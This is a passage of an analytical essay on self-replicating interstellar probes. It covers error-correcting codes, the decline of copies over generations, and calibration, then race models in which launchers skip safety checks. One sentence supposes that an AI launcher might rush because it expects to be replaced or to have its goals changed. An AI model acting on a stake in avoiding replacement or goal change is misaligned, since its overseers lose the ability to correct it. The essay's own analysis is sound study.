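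A single broken part now spoils only one wire in a bundle, and the computer fails only if many parts break at once. Adding wires to each bundle makes such a failure exponentially less likely, so the number of wires needed per bundle grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much redundancy per step as one of a million. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved that no design can avoid this logarithmic growth in redundancy for some tasks, such as working out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

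Storing information reliably requires less redundancy than computing with it. Taylor's *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) builds on a proof that memories made entirely of unreliable parts can store information reliably. In Taylor's design, the number of parts grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objects that von Neumann had to assume his intricate wiring never failed. In a large machine some wires must be long, and longer wires are more likely to break. Gács studied a simpler layout, a row of identical cells that each communicate only with their neighbours. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, two wrong cells side by side never get corrected, because each gives the other a majority. A more elaborate scheme has to exist as software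 in the cells, where errors can damage the scheme itself.

Gács found a scheme that repairs itself as well as the data, and proved that it can keep any computation reliable with moderate overhead. This greatly strengthens the general claim about reliable computing, but the proof covers only temporary faults, after which a cell works normally again. Gács admits that permanent failures may matter more in practice, and a probe would have to replace the failed parts.

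### Stopped, or only slowed?

Ellery was more cautious in 2019. In their conclusion, Ellery and Eiben describe evolutionary divergence in a growing population of self-replicating machines as inevitable and recommend codes to reduce it. They then offer three interpretations of what the codes achieve: the machines may have stopped evolving, they may keep a capacity to evolve that the codes suppress, or copying errors may still arise "later rather than sooner", so that the codes only slow evolution. By 2024, Ellery was calling error correction the key to preventing probes from evolving.

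Error-correcting codes can delay mutation, but they cannot prevent it in a lineage that goes on copying forever. No code reduces the chance of an error to zero, and Gács notes that a fixed number of unreliable cells cannot hold even one bit forever. The time they can hold it may grow exponentially with the number of cells, though, so a little extra hardware could extend that time greatly. A launcher who wants a limited number of generations, such as the 23 that Ellery thinks would suffice for the galaxy, can choose a code strong enough to make any uncorrected error very unlikely.

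"To any arbitrary degree" therefore means that the launcher must choose the degree, and a standard that suits one project may be far too lax for another. Ellery and Eiben regarded one error in 10¹⁵ bits as desirable for a population of about a million lunar machines. At that rate, nearly one in a hundred copies of Freitas's much longer blueprint would contain a wrong bit. Another layer of coding would fix this, but someone has to work out before launch that it is needed.

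### What gets past the codes

The impressive figures all depend on errors being independent. Suppose that each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of a random error, and that a fault changing all three in the same way has a one-in-a-billion chance. Voting reduces the random errors to 3 in a trillion, which makes the shared fault more than 300 times as common as the random errors that remain. Neither voting nor adding copies makes the shared fault rarer.

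Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and affects all its bits at once. Keeping copies in separate places protects against meteors, but not against bugs in shared software. If the program that writes a new probe's memory stores has a bug, it may write the same wrong bits to every store, and later votes will be unanimous. Voting also misses a flaw in the seed probe's design, because every copy has the same flaw.

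Error-correcting codes also need data that come in discrete values. If a memory cell can hold only 0 or 1 and its reading has drifted to 0.9, the computer can safely reset it to 1. But if 0.9 might have been the intended value, the computer cannot detect the error. Forethought does not expect this requirement to be much of an obstacle, since almost all AI systems use discrete numbers and digital computers can simulate analogue ones to any precision.

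But Ellery and Eiben's own lunar machine would be partly analogue. It would store its programs in digital magnetic memory, then 3D-print them as analogue neural networks made with vacuum tubes, because a conventional digital computer built from vacuum tubes would be very large. The printed circuits would vary, and Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the machine might have to fine-tune each one. This is awkward because they also want to forbid the machine to learn. Their codes would keep the stored program intact but would not guarantee that the printed circuit behaved as programmed.

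Every new probe also needs a working decoder. Ellery and Eiben want it to be simple enough for the machine to build, and calculate that a neural-network decoder for a common convolutional code would need 514 artificial neurons. A badly made decoder could corrupt a good blueprint, which the probe would then pass on to the next generation. The parent could guard against this by having each offspring read back its blueprint before release and checking the result against the parent's copy.

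Even a perfect decoder would not stop a probe from changing its goals through learning.

### Why cells copy less accurately

Living cells also correct copying errors. The enzymes that copy DNA check whether each new letter fits its partner, and they back up to replace any that don't. Some organisms also keep spare copies. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which can survive extreme radiation, carries four to ten copies of its genome. Human DNA still ends up with about one error per 100 million letters, according to Ellery and Eiben. Ellery attributes the limit to energy, since repairing physical molecules takes more of it than flipping a bit in a computer.

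Population genetics suggests another reason. In a population of N organisms, chance outweighs any reproductive advantage smaller than about 1/N. As copying becomes more accurate, fewer errors remain, so each further improvement brings a smaller advantage. Once that advantage falls below 1/N, natural selection can no longer favour the improvement effectively. In a population of 10,000, for example, a mutation that gave its carriers one extra offspring per 100,000 would spread or disappear mostly by chance.

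Before launch, engineers can choose a code that prevents errors far too rare for natural selection to act on. The limits of biological copying are therefore weak evidence about how accurately probes could copy themselves.

The same reasoning does suggest that adding a code to something that evolves would shield inaccurate copying machinery from selection, because the code would correct its mistakes. The machinery could then deteriorate until errors were about as common after correction as they had been before anyone added the code.

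A probe whose blueprint never changes would avoid this kind of evolution, but its hardware could decline in a similar way. Memory with one bad byte in a thousand and memory with one in two hundred would both almost always deliver a perfect blueprint, so the quality of a lineage's chips could fall for generations before anything visibly failed. Probes could catch the decline early by counting the errors their decoders correct and treating a rising count as a fault to repair.

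In the 2025 paper on technosignatures, Ellery claims that accurate coding also rules out an error catastrophe, in which each generation of machines builds a worse one until copying stops. This would be true if all the errors were in the blueprint, but worn tools can pass on faults too. To prevent faults in the machinery itself, Ellery relies on precise measurement and calibration, citing only a popular history of precision engineering as support.

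## The view that builders will choose speed over manufacturing accuracy

NASA's Dawn spacecraft had recently reached Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt and a good place for a probe to mine, and had found no sign of a probe there. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016), who studies ageing, proposes that other civilizations' probes get worse with each generation until they can no longer copy themselves, so their lineages die out close to home. Worn tools could cause this decline even if the blueprint stayed perfect. Builders could prevent it, but Kowald expects all of them to prefer a probe that copies itself quickly.

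### An idea from the study of ageing

Cells make proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, which follow instructions copied from DNA. Ribosomes are partly protein, so they make parts for new ribosomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that faulty ribosomes might build faultier ones, and that the errors could multiply until the cell no longer made working proteins. He thought this error catastrophe might explain ageing. The catastrophe requires no mutation, because the DNA can stay perfect while the machinery that reads it deteriorates. Eigen's error threshold, by contrast, concerns genetic sequences that are lost among their own mutants.

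In the 1970s Geoffrey Hoffmann, and then Thomas Kirkwood and Robin Holliday, worked out the mathematics and found that collapse is only one of two possible outcomes. A stripped-down version shows why. Let E be the error rate of one generation of machinery, e the errors that even perfect machinery would make, and r the number of errors in the offspring that each error in the parent causes. Then

E(next generation) = e + r × E(this generation).

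If e is 1 per cent and r is a half, the error rate rises from 1 per cent to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If r is 1.2, the error rate reaches 26 per cent by the tenth generation and keeps climbing. In the full models, a critical level of ribosome accuracy separates the two cases. Kowald notes that living cells normally stay above it.

Cells manage this with rather imprecise tools. Ribosomes get about one amino acid in 10,000 wrong, according to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, which is far more often than cells miscopy a letter of DNA. The evidence for Orgel's explanation of ageing is mixed. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* cites experiments from the 1980s that found no rise in these errors in ageing human cells or in the livers of old mice, but *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, a review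 from December 2025, again links the errors to ageing. Either way, cells have been building ribosomes with ribosomes for billions of years, so machinery that builds itself can avoid collapse without being perfect.

### Forty-five generations

Nobody knows enough about self-replicating factories to model one realistically, so Kowald offers what he calls a toy model of a lineage below the critical accuracy:

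S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

S(n) is how well a probe of generation n works compared with a perfect one, and q is the fraction of that quality kept in each round of copying. T(n) is the time that generation takes to copy itself. S_d is the quality at which copying stops, and k is a constant that scales the copying time. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5 per cent of its quality (q = 0.95) and that copying stops at 10 per cent (S_d = 0.1). He sets k to 425 so that copying takes 500 years at first, as in Freitas's mature factory, since 425/(0.95 − 0.1) = 500.

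| Generation | Quality | Years to copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | never |

Copying slows from the start, and slows drastically near the end because S(n) − S_d approaches zero. The 45th generation falls just below the cut-off and cannot reproduce.

Kowald assumes that the stars are 5 light years apart and that the probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so each flight takes 500 years. The lineage covers its first 100 light years in 29,000 years and its next 100 in 114,000. The next 20 light years take about 180,000 years more, and the lineage never gets past 225 light years. Probes that copied themselves perfectly would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

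The size of this bubble depends heavily on the 5 per cent loss per generation, which Kowald chose only for illustration. Copying stops after about ln(S_d)/ln(q) generations. If each generation lost 1 per cent, the lineage would last 229 generations and reach about 1,150 light years. At 0.1 per cent, it would last 2,300 generations and reach 11,500 light years. Longer flights would also carry it farther, since distance itself does no damage in this model.

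In the 2022 paper, Ellery responds to Kowald by pointing to error-correcting codes, but these don't fix worn tools. A better objection is that Kowald's model assumes the decline, because q is always less than 1. Kowald accepts this and agrees that engineers could build a probe whose errors level off, as they do in cells. He uses the model only to show what happens if they don't.

### Checking parts against nature

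*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) gives a simple example of how copies can get worse over generations. A mould makes a casting, the casting is used to make the next mould, and each round adds random flaws. The flaws accumulate because the latest copy is the only record of the intended shape.

A probe's blueprint is a better record because it gives the diameter of a bearing as a number, which can't wear down. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes a proof by the physicist Chiara Marletto that complex objects can reproduce accurately only if they carry a separate recipe of this kind, unless the laws of physics already contain the design. To make a bearing 20 millimetres wide from the blueprint, though, a factory still needs an accurate measure of a millimetre.

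If a probe gets its standard of length from its parent, errors can accumulate. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an online essay, describes a parent that calibrates its offspring's length sensor using its own, which reads 1 per cent high. The offspring makes parts of the wrong size, but its sensor measures them as correct. If every generation added a random error of about 1 per cent, a probe's millimetre would typically be off by nearly 7 per cent after 45 generations.

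The essay's remedy is to calibrate against things that are the same at every star, such as the light that atoms emit, the spacing of atoms in a crystal and the speed of light. Measurement scientists already do this on Earth, where since 2019 they have defined all seven base units of the international system by fixed constants of nature.

To measure length, a probe could tune a laser to the known wavelength of light from a particular atom. It would split the beam, bounce one half off a moving surface, and recombine the two. The combined light brightens and dims once for every half-wavelength the surface moves. With red light of 633 nanometres, the width of a 20-millimetre bearing is about 63,000 cycles. A badly made instrument might miscount the cycles, but it would not carry over the error in the parent probe's ruler. This calibration pushes r in the equation above towards zero for length,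 so errors level off instead of accumulating.

A factory can achieve some kinds of accuracy without an outside standard. Toolmakers have long produced flat metal plates by grinding three of them against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together even if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat. Chirikjian suggests using symmetry in a similar way. If a wheel should have six identical spokes, random flaws will affect each one differently, and the factory can correct each spoke towards the average of all six, although this would not help if a faulty ruler had made them all too long.

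Testing parts before assembly also helps. A machine with 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having no defects. But according to the essay, Ralph Merkle showed in 1997 that a factory can tolerate such failure rates if it tests each module and replaces the bad ones before using them in larger assemblies.

Chirikjian still expects manufacturing errors to reduce function over the generations despite any attempt to correct them, but gives no calculation. The history of engineering is some evidence against this, since people have repeatedly used crude machine tools to make more precise ones, although they had the support of a whole civilization. Ellery's reply that measurement and calibration would preserve manufacturing accuracy is therefore right in principle, but it depends on a probe being able to build good instruments and test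 for every kind of fault that matters.

### What a ruler cannot detect

Some of those faults are unrelated to size. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, a reply to readers of his earlier article, Marinko (2026) gives the example of a bearing made of dirty steel. A particle of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack, and under constant load the bearing fails. Metallurgists on Earth work hard to keep such particles out, but in weak gravity, molten steel and rock may not separate properly and could freeze together.

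This bearing would pass a laser inspection because its diameter is correct. To find the fault, a probe would have to send sound waves through each bearing or cut open samples from every batch. One reader suggested spinning the factory to create artificial gravity, which should help the steel and rock separate but would give the probe another large machine to build.

Each new factory starts with fresh ore, so dirty steel in one factory will make later generations worse only if the bad bearings made from it go into the lathes and instruments that make the next generation's parts.

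The ore may also vary. Ellery expects asteroids elsewhere to resemble ours, partly because white dwarf stars within about 650 light years have swallowed rocky bodies made mostly of the same elements. This is good evidence that iron and silicon will be available, but weaker evidence about impurities. A little extra sulphur or phosphorus can make steel brittle, so a recipe that worked at one star could produce poor steel at the next, even with a perfect blueprint and new tools. The probe would have to analyse its ore and adjust the recipe, so its builders could not fix every procedure in advance.

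Most of Marinko's other doubts are about whether a probe could make even one copy, and he has withdrawn or softened some of them. He now accepts that carbon is plentiful, since some asteroids are 3 to 5 per cent organic material, although a probe would still have to concentrate it. He also accepts that magnetic fields could hold molten nickel-iron without a crucible. But extracting metal from oxides still takes a lined furnace, and neither he nor his readers have a good way to make computer chips. These problems could prevent replication altogether, but they give no reason to think that a probe that had solved them would build worse copies than its parent did.

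A probe could instead carry the parts it cannot make. This would limit the number of probes that could be built, but the last could be as good as the first. If a seed probe left home with 1,000 sets of chips, and every probe built two offspring and split its remaining chips between them, the supply would run out during the ninth generation.

Ageing has more to do with fidelity. In his first article, Marinko points out that we have almost no experience of machines older than about 50 years, the age of the Voyager spacecraft. Over longer periods, radiation makes materials brittle, tiny metal whiskers grow, and repair systems age too. Freitas's probe would spend only about 50 years in flight, but its factory would have to work for a thousand. Tools that deteriorate over that time would have to make their own replacements, so each factory would have to renew its standards as well as its machines.

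### Why builders might accept the decline

Kowald's economic argument begins with ordinary projects. A civilization builds mining robots for its own asteroids, then sends outposts to neighbouring stars for research and early warning of attack. Once those outposts can build telescopes and power stations, they need little more than extra blueprints to copy themselves.

However, each star farther out is worth less because it poses less of a threat, adds less to scientific knowledge, and takes longer to reach. Even with perfect copying, probes would need 40,000 years to get 200 light years from home. Kowald guesses from the longest-lived animals that intelligent beings live for 100 to 200 years, or around 1,000 if they abolish ageing and die only from disease and accidents. Such beings would want probes that explore the neighbourhood but would have no use for ones that can copy themselves forever.

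Builders would want their probes quickly. Kowald sketches how the time needed for the first copy depends on accuracy. If accuracy is very low, the factory never produces a working probe. If it is a little higher, copying succeeds but is slow, because the factory's own equipment works badly. If accuracy is very high, copying is also slow, because the factory rejects more parts, builds more inspection machines and needs finer tools. Copying is fastest somewhere in between, and Kowald places that point below the critical accuracy needed for an endless lineage. He expects builders to choose a design between the two, accurate enough for only a few useful generations.

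Chirikjian gives another reason to accept machines that eventually stop copying themselves. For mining in space, they would be a great success if they multiplied the original investment 10 to 100 times before stopping, while machines that never stopped might be dangerous.

The weak point in Kowald's argument is his claim that the fastest design falls below the critical accuracy. He draws the curve of copying speed against accuracy from general reasoning, without measurements, and that reasoning doesn't establish whether copying is fastest below or above the critical accuracy. If it is fastest above, an impatient builder would choose a stable design anyway.

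Even if he has placed it correctly, the gain from haste may be small. Suppose an accurate probe takes 550 years to copy itself instead of 500 and never gets worse. If its hasty rival follows the toy model, the rival's lead peaks at about 70 years in the second generation and disappears by the fifth, about 5,300 years after launch. If accuracy instead added 50 per cent to the copying time, the hasty probe would at one point lead by about 1,050 years and would stay ahead until the 14th generation. An impatient builder might well choose haste in that case.

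The argument depends on how much time and material accurate manufacturing would require, which nobody has worked out. Freitas's rough estimate that Verifiers would make up 0.1 per cent of the factory's mass suggests that inspection would require little equipment, but it leaves out rejected parts and finer tools. Marinko thinks self-replication is "cheap if you can pay in error and time", as living things do by discarding most of their offspring, but extremely demanding for a machine that must be precise and keep to a schedule. He has begun a public design study, Project Hephaistos, to work out the requirements. If copying takes only a few years and flights about a century, as Ellery expects, doubling the copying time from five years to ten would lengthen each cycle by only about 5 per cent.

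### Launchers who can wait

Kowald's builders sacrifice manufacturing accuracy because they are impatient. They would do the same if they were alone in the galaxy, so a treaty between rivals would not change their choice. Competition could even push them towards accuracy, since a lineage of probes that stops at 225 light years leaves everything beyond to someone else.

Short-lived people can still plan for the distant future, since a state, a religion or a foundation can pursue aims that its members will not live to see. Kowald needs every civilization to choose speed over accuracy, because he is trying to explain why no probe has arrived from any of them. Ellery objects to such explanations in general, arguing that a single exception is enough to fill the galaxy. That objection is persuasive here. Kowald's account is plausible for many launchers, but it fails as a universal rule if even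 one is patient and has the resources to build accurately.

Kowald assumes mortal, biological builders, while Ellery thinks long-lived civilizations may turn into machine intelligences. An AI launcher that can repair and copy itself has no limited lifespan to make it hurry. Kowald's other assumption, that resources are limited, applies to machines too, so the launcher might still be impatient. It might also prefer quick results if it expected someone to replace it or change its goals.

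Even if most launchers are hasty, their probe lineages will die out near home, and the more accurate lineages of the few patient launchers will settle the rest of the galaxy.

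## The view that a race would cut checking short

Kowald's builders hurry because they are mortal, but even a patient launcher might hurry if someone else could reach the stars first. On this view, launchers in a race will send their seed probes before anyone has finished checking the design, and perhaps before anyone has decided what the probes should try to do.

### What a lone launcher loses by waiting

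Without a rival, a civilization would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something launched today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year a year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

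In absolute terms, this means losing about three galaxies a year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, accepts that this might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but argues that what matters is the relative loss, which stays small for a very long time. In the 2021 paper, Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put only about one reachable galaxy in 5,000 out of range, and waiting 100 million years about one in 50. The loss reaches a fifth after a billion years and four-fifths after ten billion.

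By the same figures, about one in 5 million of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach during Freitas's 1,000-year rehearsal, so a lone launcher should accept the delay if it improves the odds of success by even one part in 5 million. A launcher who wants only the Milky Way would lose no stars to cosmic expansion, since gravity holds the galaxy together.

Waiting can also produce faster probes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a study of how quickly a civilization could settle the universe, gives the condition for a delay to pay off:

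L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Here L is the distance to the destination, v₁ is the speed of the probe that is ready now, v₂ is the speed of a better probe, and d is the wait for the better probe. Suppose the destination is a billion light years away and today's probe travels at half the speed of light. A probe that is 0.1 per cent faster would cut about 2 million years from the journey, so it would be worth waiting a million years for. The usual advice to a lone launcher is therefore to spend as long as the research needs and then launch a very fast probe.

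The advice looks weaker for short trips. If Freitas's probe flew 0.1 per cent faster, it would reach Barnard's Star only about 18 days sooner. But a lineage repeats its cycle thousands of times, and any improvement applies to every repetition. Freitas's probes would need 8.75 million years to travel 50,000 light years, moving 6 light years in each 1,050-year cycle. If the rehearsal shortened the cycle by 1 per cent, it would save 87,500 years on that journey.

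One objection is that the nearest stars and galaxies would supply material and energy for further research, so a launcher should settle them early and send better probes to the rest later. This would make expansion faster, but the early probes would launch before anyone had finished checking them.

### Adding a rival

The advice to take time before launching assumes that one launcher decides for everyone. If there are several, a launcher that waits may find the nearby stars occupied by a rival with other plans, who could block probes passing through or prevent the launch. The hasty side might not fall behind in research, because it could launch slow probes now and copy the waiting side's faster design later.

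A more pessimistic argument is that launchers may well learn to build probes that travel almost as fast as physics allows before they settle the philosophical question of what to do with a galaxy. If so, a race would force them to launch as soon as the engineering was finished, and their probes would carry goals that the launchers might have rejected after more thought. The race would also slow that thinking, since each side would put most of its computing power into winning.

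The standard reply is that a launcher who waits a few years can build slightly faster probes and overtake the rushed ones. How well this works depends on how fast the rushed probes are. Suppose they travel directly to their targets at 95 per cent of the speed of light, and a second launcher starts 1,000 years later with probes that reach 99 per cent. The later probes take the lead after about 23,500 light years, so they reach much of the Milky Way first. But if the first probes already travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, nothing launched later can gain more than about 100 years on them over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy. The reply mostly fails for probes this fast, which are the kind the pessimists have in mind.

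A late starter with a slightly shorter cycle does better against slow lineages. If one launcher's Freitas-style probes had a 1,000-year head start, a rival lineage with a cycle 1 per cent shorter would catch up after about 95 hops, or 570 light years. It would still have to get past the stars already claimed, but most of the galaxy would be open.

Some launchers might wait even if they expected to lose almost everything. A launcher with very exact ideas about what a good future is could prefer one probe with the right goals to a trillion with goals chosen in haste. A launcher who thinks goals chosen in haste would be nearly right has much less reason to wait.

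### Two launchers and one galaxy

A simple example shows how a race can lead two sensible launchers to skip checks that both would like to make. Suppose that careful checking raises the chance that a seed probe has sound goals from 0.5 to 0.9, and that whoever launches first takes the whole galaxy. If both launch at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. Each launcher cares only about a galaxy settled by its own probes with sound goals, and has these chances of getting it:

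| | Rival waits to check | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Launcher waits to check** | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Launcher rushes** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Rushing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 0.5 instead of 0.45 if the rival waits and 0.25 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 0.25 each, although they would have got 0.45 each if both had waited. The chance that the galaxy ends up with sound goals from either side falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

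Now suppose each launcher values its own success at 1 and its rival's at v. If both wait, each expects 0.45 + 0.45v. A launcher that rushes while its rival waits expects 0.5, since the rival then gets nothing. Waiting together is stable when 0.45 + 0.45v is larger than 0.5, which requires only that each launcher value its rival's success more than one ninth as much as its own.

But rushing together also remains stable until v reaches 1. Between one ninth and 1, the best choice depends on what each launcher expects of the other. If v is a half, waiting is the better choice for a launcher who thinks the rival is more than 42 per cent likely to wait. If v is a fifth, that figure rises to 83 per cent. More rivals also make waiting harder to sustain, because each launcher has a smaller chance of winning if they all wait. With ten launchers, v would have to be more than about a half for waiting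 to be stable.

Other changes to the example make the trap much easier to escape:

- If checking at least doubles the chance of sound goals, say from 0.4 to 0.9, then waiting together is stable even between launchers who care nothing for each other's success.
- If a galaxy full of probes with unsound goals is worse than an empty one, rushing looks less attractive. Waiting together becomes stable when a launcher would count that outcome as a loss at least an eighth as large as the gain from success.
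- If the launcher who starts late still gets a tenth of the galaxy, waiting together is again stable. If it gets more than about 28 per cent, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The assumption that the winner takes everything therefore matters a great deal, and it is most plausible for probes that travel near the speed of light from the start.

### Rivals, information and skimped safety

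Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a more general version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their subject is the race to build powerful AI, but they note that the model also fits other technology races in which being first is a large advantage.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. (The v in the two-launcher example is the same as 1 − e.)

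Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth es, because enmity matters only if the project succeeds. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it would now win with a riskier project, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

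s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, so that the greatest possible skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

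| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When all the capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a leader with a comfortable margin can be fully safe. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, however, when both skill and enmity are low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

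For probes, the safety level that teams choose depends a good deal on μ. If the alternative to skipping checks is Freitas's 1,000-year rehearsal, and the most skilful team could finish its engineering at most 50 years before the least skilful, then μ is 0.05. Two bitter rivals who knew nothing about their capabilities would then choose a safety level of 0.025, which is close to launching with no checks at all.

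The model overstates the danger in one respect, because it treats every unit of checking as equally useful. The first few years of a rehearsal might well reveal most of the faults, and two launchers could then skip the remaining centuries without adding much risk. They would still miss any fault that appears only when a mature factory builds its first probe.

Rivals sometimes slow down. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model's goals match those its makers intend). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the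 delay. The example shows that a competitor may give up part of a lead for safety. Unlike a company that loses six weeks, though, a launcher who loses the galaxy cannot catch up.

### The race after launch

Even if all launchers checked their seed probes properly, they could still set off a race among the probes. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses an economist's model of interstellar settlement to ask what kind of settler ends up at the frontier. His main assumptions are that settlers differ in what they value, or can change; that each settlement decides for itself how to expand; and that nobody can enforce a claim to an unoccupied star, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

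In this model, settlers land at a star, build up resources, and send out probes to settle further stars. The time from one generation to the next is

T = s + δ + x/v,

where s is now the time spent at the star before launching, δ is the time it takes to stop at the next one, x is the distance between them and v is the speed of flight. The lineage's average speed is x/T. If a settlement launches N probes, and A probes have to set out for one to survive the journey, it founds N/A new settlements on average.

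If N/A is more than 1 at the frontier, the leading settlers multiply as they go and have probes to spare. Some of them could give up part of this surplus to move faster, by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther. As long as they don't die out, their descendants will pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat until no surplus is left. At a stable frontier, then, settlers travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average exactly one probe from each star survives to settle another.

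This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. Most settlers might prefer to stay and build something lasting, but those who stayed would not be at the frontier.

Hanson's result implies that a race would discourage some kinds of checking but not all. Frontier settlers gain greatly from probes that survive the flight. If the risk per light year is constant, he calculates, a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are twice as tough again. A check that catches a weak hull or a faulty engine could therefore be worthwhile, and selection at the frontier would keep it. Selection would discard a check that catches a change in goals, because it adds nothing to speed or survival unless the new goals make the probe slower.

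How much a race would shorten checking depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If a lineage spends 500 years in flight and 500 years building, 50 years of checks lengthen its cycle from 1,000 years to 1,050, so it makes 20 hops in the time an unchecked rival makes 21. If flight and building take only 10 years each, the same checks lengthen the cycle from 20 years to 70, so each hop takes 3.5 times as long. In the time the unchecked lineage needs to fill a sphere of stars, the checked one could cover about 86 per cent of that volume in the first case and about 2 per cent in the second.

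Over thousands of hops, even a lineage that is only 5 per cent slower will lose the frontier completely. But if, as Ellery thinks, 23 generations are enough to settle the galaxy, that lineage would finish only about one generation late. Discussing Hanson's model, Sandberg points out that short hops give selection many generations in which to act, while probes that fly directly to distant targets go through only a few.

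Selection also requires lineages that differ. If a single launcher sent out every seed probe, and error-correcting codes protected the instruction to check, no lineage that skips checking would appear. If several launchers with different standards sent out probes, the lineages would differ from the start, without mutation.

Selection also favours some delay before launch. Hanson finds that, under the same constant risk, even frontier settlers should wait to launch until the growth of their resources begins to slow, since staying longer gives them more to launch with. They could use that time for checking. In Freitas's design, the factory grows for 500 years before it starts building a new probe, which leaves ample time to test the stored data and software.

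Hanson also allows for slower waves of settlers behind the frontier, who would use what the first wave left, though he notes that his model barely covers them. A wave that moved at less than 79 per cent of the speed of the first would cover less than half the volume in the same time. Careful lineages might make up such a wave, but whether the leftovers would be worth having is both a moral and a practical question.

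### Keeping the checks without losing the race

Checks lengthen the cycle only if other work stops while they run. A probe that flies for 500 years can compare its memory stores and test its software on the way, so the 50 years of checks in the slow example need not delay it. In the fast example, 10 of the 50 years would fit into the flight, and the lineage would be 3 times slower instead of 3.5. Extra computers might shorten the remaining 40 years of checks.

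The parent could also keep testing an identical copy at home after launch. Freitas's probe takes about 50 years to fly 6 light years, whereas a radio signal takes 6, so the parent would have about 44 years to find a fault and send an order to stop, provided the probe obeyed it. If the probe travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the parent would have about three weeks. Neither method can test a factory that doesn't exist yet, and both work only if someone knows how to test for sound goals.

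Resources may also matter more than launch dates. Sandberg considers civilizations so advanced that they can turn matter entirely into energy. If a launcher makes a fraction f of its material into probes and uses the rest to propel them, their top speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. A launcher that uses half its material for probes gets a speed of 87 per cent of c. A rival with twice the material could send the same mass of probes to the same targets at 97 per cent. Over 100,000 light years, the richer launcher's probes would save about 12,000 years, which is enough for Freitas's rehearsal many times over. Over 1,000 light years they would save only about 120 years, so the richer launcher could not finish the rehearsal and still win the nearby stars.

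Sandberg concludes that if each side can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins. This is consistent with the finding that public knowledge makes races more dangerous. In both models, a leader who can see that it is far ahead can be careful. The danger comes from close rivals, and from weak ones who know they would lose a fair race. Sandberg expects a weaker side to be tempted to launch early in secret, or to gamble on probes that will probably fail but might arrive first.

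Gathering resources can even beat a head start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group that launched directly would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their material for a faster launch, it can get there in 214 years. It wins only if it gathers material for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have done the same, so its mistake was to aim for the distant target too soon. But groups that follow this strategy would compete for the nearby stars, where a short delay matters most.

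An agreement could remove the reason to race. Suppose the two launchers in the earlier example divided the galaxy in half before launch and both kept to the deal. Each would get 0.45 by checking and 0.25 by rushing, whatever the other did, so both would check. Sandberg argues that such ground rules must be in place before the settlers lose contact, because nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances afterwards. The probes would have to stay within their half for as long as the lineages lasted, so the launchers would have to build the agreement into the probes' goals. Each launcher would also need some way to confirm that the other had done so.

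## How many copies settlement needs, and how rare errors must be

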